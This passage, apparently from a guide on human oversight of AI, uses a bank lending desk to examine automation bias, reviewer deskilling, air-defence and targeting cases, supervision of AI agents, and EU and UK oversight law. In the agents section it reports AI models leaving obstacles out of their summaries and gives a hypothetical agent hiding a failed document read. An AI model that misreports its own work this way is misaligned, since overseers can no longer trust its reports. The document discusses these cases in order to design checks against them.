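where b is the chance that the bank discovers and blames a mistaken override, and m the chance that it does so for a missed error. If the bank finds every mistaken override but only one missed error in ten, the officer has to be 91 per cent sure before objecting. If it finds both equally often, 50 per cent is enough.

The bank can bring the two closer by drawing a random sample of all decisions and asking officers to explain each one briefly, whether they confirmed or overrode the recommendation. An independent check of the same sample then shows which decisions were wrong.

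### When the reviewer takes the blame

Blame after an accident often falls on the person nearest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

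The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 is one of Elish's main cases. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe was clogging and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error in their headlines. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to treating these as the whole explanation.

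An organisation can make the same error about people who were never meant to oversee the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* how a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office, which was ordinary software rather than AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who relied on its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the accounts were wrong.

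A lending officer with 72 seconds to review a file might miss a forged payslip and face a disciplinary hearing. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have enough causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Signing a file doesn't give the officer any of these. The bank's managers may also be responsible, since they decided how many files the officer had to review. This argument concerns moral responsibility, and legal liability can follow other rules.

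Before blaming the officer, the bank can give the same file to ten colleagues, mixed in with other files, and allow them the same 72 seconds to review each one. If eight of them also miss the forgery, replacing the officer won't solve the problem.

Reviewers seem to notice when they have nothing left to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Six actions appeared each time, but an AI could grey out some that it considered unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

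Participants with a single action left felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. The other three groups did not differ detectably. People with one action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Their position resembles that of a loan officer who can only confirm a recommendation or leave the file unprocessed.

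Narrowing people's choice of actions improved decisions only in the group left with one action, which also decided faster. An operator who wants that improvement should ask what role the person still has when only one action is left. The study measured how responsible people felt, so it can't show whom others would blame, or whether feeling less responsible makes people check less. It is also unclear how responsible participants held the AI, because the abstract reports no difference between the groups but the results include a significant one between people with one action and people with six.

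Adding a second reviewer can dilute responsibility further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* discusses a hiring example with two designated overseers and notes that each might leave the problem to the other. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A second officer who sees the same recommendation and signs the same form may therefore add little, so the bank should name the officer who has to act on each kind of problem.

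### Losing the skill to disagree

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who only monitor a process lose the skill to take it over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this from medical AI. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it.

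The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the confidence interval for its size runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational and had no centres without AI for comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Even if the AI caused it, the doctors may have kept their skill and merely become used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that might wear off after a few weeks of unaided work. The study also didn't test whether the doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. It gives the bank a good reason to measure its officers' unaided accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how far that accuracy will fall.

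In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the plane into a stall. All 228 people on board died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that analysts asked whether years of automated protection had eroded the pilots' skills. But a flurry of warnings also made it very hard for the crew to understand what was happening, and one accident isn't enough to separate the two causes.

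The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that human oversight loses value with each task that people hand over. It asks when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years loses the ability to notice a missing clause. It recommends that people regularly work without the system, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. It is an opinion article and cites no trial of this remedy, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

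Unaided practice on live applications would harm some applicants. In the running example, officers get 20 files in 100 wrong alone and 9 with the recommendation, so every 100 practice files would add 11 wrong decisions. Officers can avoid this by practising on old files with known answers. The desk needs about 290 files in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. Ten officers sharing these files, at nine minutes a file, would each spend a little over four hours, perhaps twice a year.

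New officers have no earlier skill to preserve, so they should learn to decide applications before they see any recommendations. Their training on the system should then include its mistakes. *Check the box!* describes studies of process control in which people who had experienced a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards.

An update can make this training out of date. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that when Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in two million cars in December 2023, drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. If a bank updates its scoring system in the same way, its officers are left looking for the errors that the previous version made.

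### Two ways of running the same kind of weapon

Much of how people work with a machine depends on the organisation around them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch missiles at them without human input, but the Army and Navy have used the systems very differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
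|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a radar contact, even when the system could do so itself |
| Training | Critics described it as rote drill | Manuals warned that parts of the system could fail |
| Best-known failure | In 2003, Patriot misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people |
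| The crew's part | In some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed a wrong identification | The crew misread correct information |

In 2003, Patriot crews fired at the wrong aircraft in several incidents, some of them in semi-automatic mode, in which nothing launches until a person confirms. But the doctrine favoured speed, drills had given crews little practice in judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the displays and software.

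The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack. At a lending desk, this would be a false override. Training reviewers only to be sceptical can make such errors more common.

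These cases can't show which service had the safer approach, because the accidents happened 15 years apart against different threats, and a fair comparison would also have to count the engagements that each system and crew handled correctly. They do show that what happens when time runs out is important. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews to seek more information about a contact that did not identify itself, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A bank can choose a much safer default and let an unread file wait until the next day.

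### The strike on the school in Minab

A more recent case may involve over-reliance on AI, but the public evidence is incomplete. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, an AI targeting system that Palantir supplies. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

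Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if people relied on the software too much, because a system can process old information correctly and still present a school as a target. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

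Knowing that a human made the final decision is of little use without also knowing what that person saw and how long they had. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked in parallel, and some targets may have been reviewed for weeks beforehand, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing the school. An investigation would have to establish that time, whether the reviewers could see how old the images were, and what happened to the warnings.

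### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often see even less of the work than a loan officer does. Suppose the bank uses an agent to collect an applicant's documents, request missing ones, write a summary and prepare the letter. The officer sees the summary and some approval requests, in which the agent pauses for permission to take a step.

In a 2026 engineering post about Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of such requests. This agreement rate has the same weakness as the one at the lending desk. If 1 request in 100 was harmful, the 7 in 100 that users refused could have included all the harmful ones or none.

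Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may interrupt more because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gives them no other chance to correct it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which interruptions were justified and which mistakes users missed.

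A bank can save its officers' attention for irreversible steps, such as sending a refusal letter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If the bank's agents took 1,000 actions a day with the same share, reviewing all of them for 72 seconds each would take 20 hours, while reviewing only the 8 irreversible ones for ten minutes each would take 80 minutes. Someone has to notice a reversible mistake before anyone can reverse it, so officers should also read the full record of a random sample of finished tasks.

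Longer reviews don't help if the AI's summary leaves out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

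At the bank, the agent might fail to open the second of two payslips, estimate the income from the first, and write a summary that doesn't mention the problem. Even an officer who reads every word will find nothing to question. This officer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and would be easy to blame for the wrong decision.

The remedy is for the officer to compare the summary with a log from the software that runs the agent. This log can list every document the agent requested, whether each one opened, and which steps failed. The bank can test this check by hiding a failed step in an old case and seeing whether the officer notices, first with the summary alone and then with the log as well.

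When several agents pass work to one another, any single summary or list may not show how an error arose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible. If so, the bank would do better to limit what the agents can do by themselves, hold their results until a reviewer has checked a sample, and give the reviewer the authority to stop the whole batch.

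## Showing that a legal duty of oversight is met

From December 2027, European Union law will require banks that score loan applicants with AI to assign oversight to people with the right training, authority and support. An inspector may ask for proof that they have done so. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and a bank could break it even while complying with the new oversight requirement.

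### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the bank is a deployer and the system's supplier is a provider. A bank that builds its own system is both. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

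- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, defined as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For lending, the article does not specify a number of reviewers, a minimum time per file or the share of errors that reviewers must catch.

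The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, but this concession doesn't cover the duty to assign competent people.

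Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short to detect drift, since the alarm in the earlier example took about five quarters to sound. The bank should keep the relevant logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

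These rules cover systems already in use on the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs its system in 2027 might therefore stay exempt for years. Counting on this would be unwise, because the supplier's next redesign could end the exemption, and the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### When a reviewed score is still an automated decision

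Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal is about an individual and has such effects, but an officer's signature might seem to show that it doesn't rest solely on automated processing.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA explained its scoring to OQ only in general terms and said its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article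 22 GDPR*, the Court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains the gap the Court wanted to close. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't because it lacks the information.

This reasoning fits less well when a bank runs the scoring system itself and can be asked to explain it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nevertheless read the ruling broadly. On their reading, a decision is automated if the score was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. Trained officers who know about automation bias could then meet the AI Act's requirements and still issue automated decisions.

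The agreement rate is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 applicants and officers change 50 recommendations, so that agreement is 95 per cent. If they approve 25 of those 100 applicants and refuse 25 of the other 900, 75 per cent of negative recommendations lead to refusal. If they instead approve only 2 of the 100 and refuse 48 of the others, agreement is still 95 per cent, but 98 per cent of negative recommendations lead to refusal, which is much closer to how the banks in SCHUFA acted.

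No court has set a percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. Even 98 per cent agreement with the system isn't conclusive, because officers might have refused the same people without it. The bank's best evidence would be decisions that officers recorded before they saw the recommendation.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applicants don't have to invoke. A lack of complaints is therefore no defence. The bank needs an exception, which applies if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the SCHUFA case back to a German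 court to decide whether national law provided an exception.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. The campaign network EDRi (2026) says the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the change. The bank should plan around the existing text until a new one becomes law.

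### Whether awareness is enough

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in its legislative history to explain why. They mainly criticize the Act for requiring only that reviewers be enabled to stay aware of the bias. Awareness may not change what people do, and some useful remedies, such as a lighter workload, don't raise awareness.

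They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 makes the provider responsible, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls how many files each officer reviews, how tired they are and what happens to those who object. Providers might consider the duty met once they have issued a notice that people tend to over-rely on machines. They might also design systems that encourage officers to reject too much, since false overrides hurt the bank and its applicants rather than the provider.

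Much of this criticism weakens when one reads Articles 14 and 26 together. Awareness of automation bias is one of five abilities listed in Article 14, and the overall standard is that people can oversee the system effectively. Article 14 also expressly covers interface design and requires measures that suit the context of use. If the provider's instructions limit an officer to 60 files a day, Article 26 requires the bank to follow them. The bank must also provide training, authority and support, whatever the instructions contain. Prescribing one remedy by law would be unwise because a measure that helps in one setting can fail or slow down work in another.

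Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They argue that a duty to enable awareness is meaningless unless someone checks that it works, and that deployers plausibly share that duty. The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone can prove a breach than about what the law can require. A single wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, and nobody can observe awareness directly. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

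They also point out that people may disagree about which decisions were right. In their example, a provider considers a hiring system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold.

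They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. At a lending desk, most of the cost would be officers' time, and the bank already has old files to test the officers with.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify another gap in a clause that lets providers exempt some Annex III systems that they themselves judge to be low-risk. A system that only supports a human decision might qualify for this exemption, even though automation bias could make its advice decisive. The gap matters less for lending, because credit scoring involves profiling people, and the same article always classes Annex III systems that do this as high-risk.

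### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025, rejects twelve common assumptions about human oversight.

| Assumption | Why the EDPS rejects it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, as when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
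| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not detect its own limits, or may have no way to hand over |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Recommendations shape which options people consider |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Accepting an output because a machine produced it amounts to automation |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if an override proves wrong |
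| People and machines work better together | A badly designed pair can combine the weaknesses of both |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Advisers at Polish job centres had excessive workloads, and some managers banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations made treatment choices less accurate |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Defects can be subtle, and relying on reviewers can discourage proper testing |
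| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in reading a violence-risk score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Few people can take over suddenly after a long period of monitoring |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets that put the number of debt notices above their accuracy |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some of the assumptions do hold in some settings, as the Swedish breast-screening trial found that radiologists and AI can work well together. The table is most useful as a list of questions for an inspector. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is acting autonomously and to design the oversight accordingly. The EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law, but its advice fits the SCHUFA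 ruling.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

The EDPS warns that using people as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and makes the same argument. It finds that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it goes wrong. This resembles human-washing, except that the agency may sincerely believe in the review.

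Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A private bank has no such public process, but it can adopt the requirement for evidence. Before the system handles real applications, the bank could use old files to measure the share of the system's errors that its officers catch. If that share is too low, the bank could redesign the review process or decide not to launch. But delay can also lead to more errors, since officers in the running example make fewer than half as many errors with the system's help as without it. The test should therefore compare the new arrangement with the old one rather than require perfect oversight, which would keep the worse arrangement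 in place.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. In long-standing guidance, the Information Commissioner similarly asks whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has the discretion to change it.

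The definition is similar to the European one, but the consequences of failing to meet it differ. A British lender may generally make significant automated decisions if it tells applicants, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An EU lender needs one of the three exceptions. A British lender therefore gains less from a token review, because it can lawfully admit that the decision is automated and offer a proper review to applicants who ask for one.

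### A file for the inspector

There is no official threshold yet for adequate human oversight. The EDPS calls for standard measures of it, and *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, notes that following the Act's harmonised standards will create a presumption of compliance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers guidance in its *Human oversight guideline*, which uses the Act's 2024 text, so readers will need the amended law for current dates.

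Many organisations have little evidence that they meet the duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that have no approved note on whether their system is high-risk and offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A lending desk could assemble the following file as evidence.

| Document | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note on the system's risk class | The bank worked out which duties apply | That it meets them |
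| Fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires before a deployer scores creditworthiness | The bank considered who might be harmed | That its safeguards work |
| Provider's instructions, with the bank's action on each | The bank put the specified measures in place | That those measures suit this desk |
| Names, powers and training records of reviewers | Particular people have the job and some preparation | That they notice errors or dare to object |
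| Files per officer, time stamps and documents opened | Whether a proper review was possible | That an officer who took longer read carefully |
| Overrides traced to the letters applicants received | Officers' changes take effect | That the changes were right, or that officers caught the other errors |
| Decisions recorded before officers saw the recommendation | Officers formed a view of their own | That the view was correct, or free of the system's past influence |
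| Planted-error results, with false overrides | How often officers caught errors of the kinds tested | That they catch other kinds, or notice drift |
| Quarterly comparison with a blind panel | Whether decisions still follow the lending rule | That the rule itself is lawful |
| Refusal letters and appeal records | The bank told applicants about the system and answered those who objected | That it treated the others correctly |
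| Record of faults found and action taken | The bank responds to what it learns | That it has found every fault |

The first four documents describe the oversight arrangement, and the bank could write them all before anyone had reviewed any applications. The planted-error results and the panel's comparison are the strongest evidence that the arrangement works. Time stamps are more useful for showing that a proper review did not happen than for proving that it did. If a file needs nine minutes and an officer confirmed it in twenty seconds without opening the payslips, the review was inadequate even if the officer has a training certificate.

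An organisation whose reviewers almost always accept a system's recommendations needs to explain why in its file. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. An inspector can't judge that figure without knowing the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that police rejected.

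Testing also creates a legal risk for the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could serve as evidence that an organisation failed in its duty. A bank that measures a catch rate of 55 per cent therefore has a damaging document on file that a competitor could avoid by never testing. Inspectors can correct this incentive not to test by treating a missing test as a more serious failing than a mediocre result. The bank should file each result with the date, the person responsible, what they changed and the result of the next test.

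An inspector with only a morning could pick ten recent refusals at random and ask the bank to reconstruct, for each one, what the officer saw, which documents they opened, how long they took, which part of the lending rule justified the refusal and what the applicant was told. If the bank can't do this even for a date it chooses itself, it should fix its records before adding more policies to the file.
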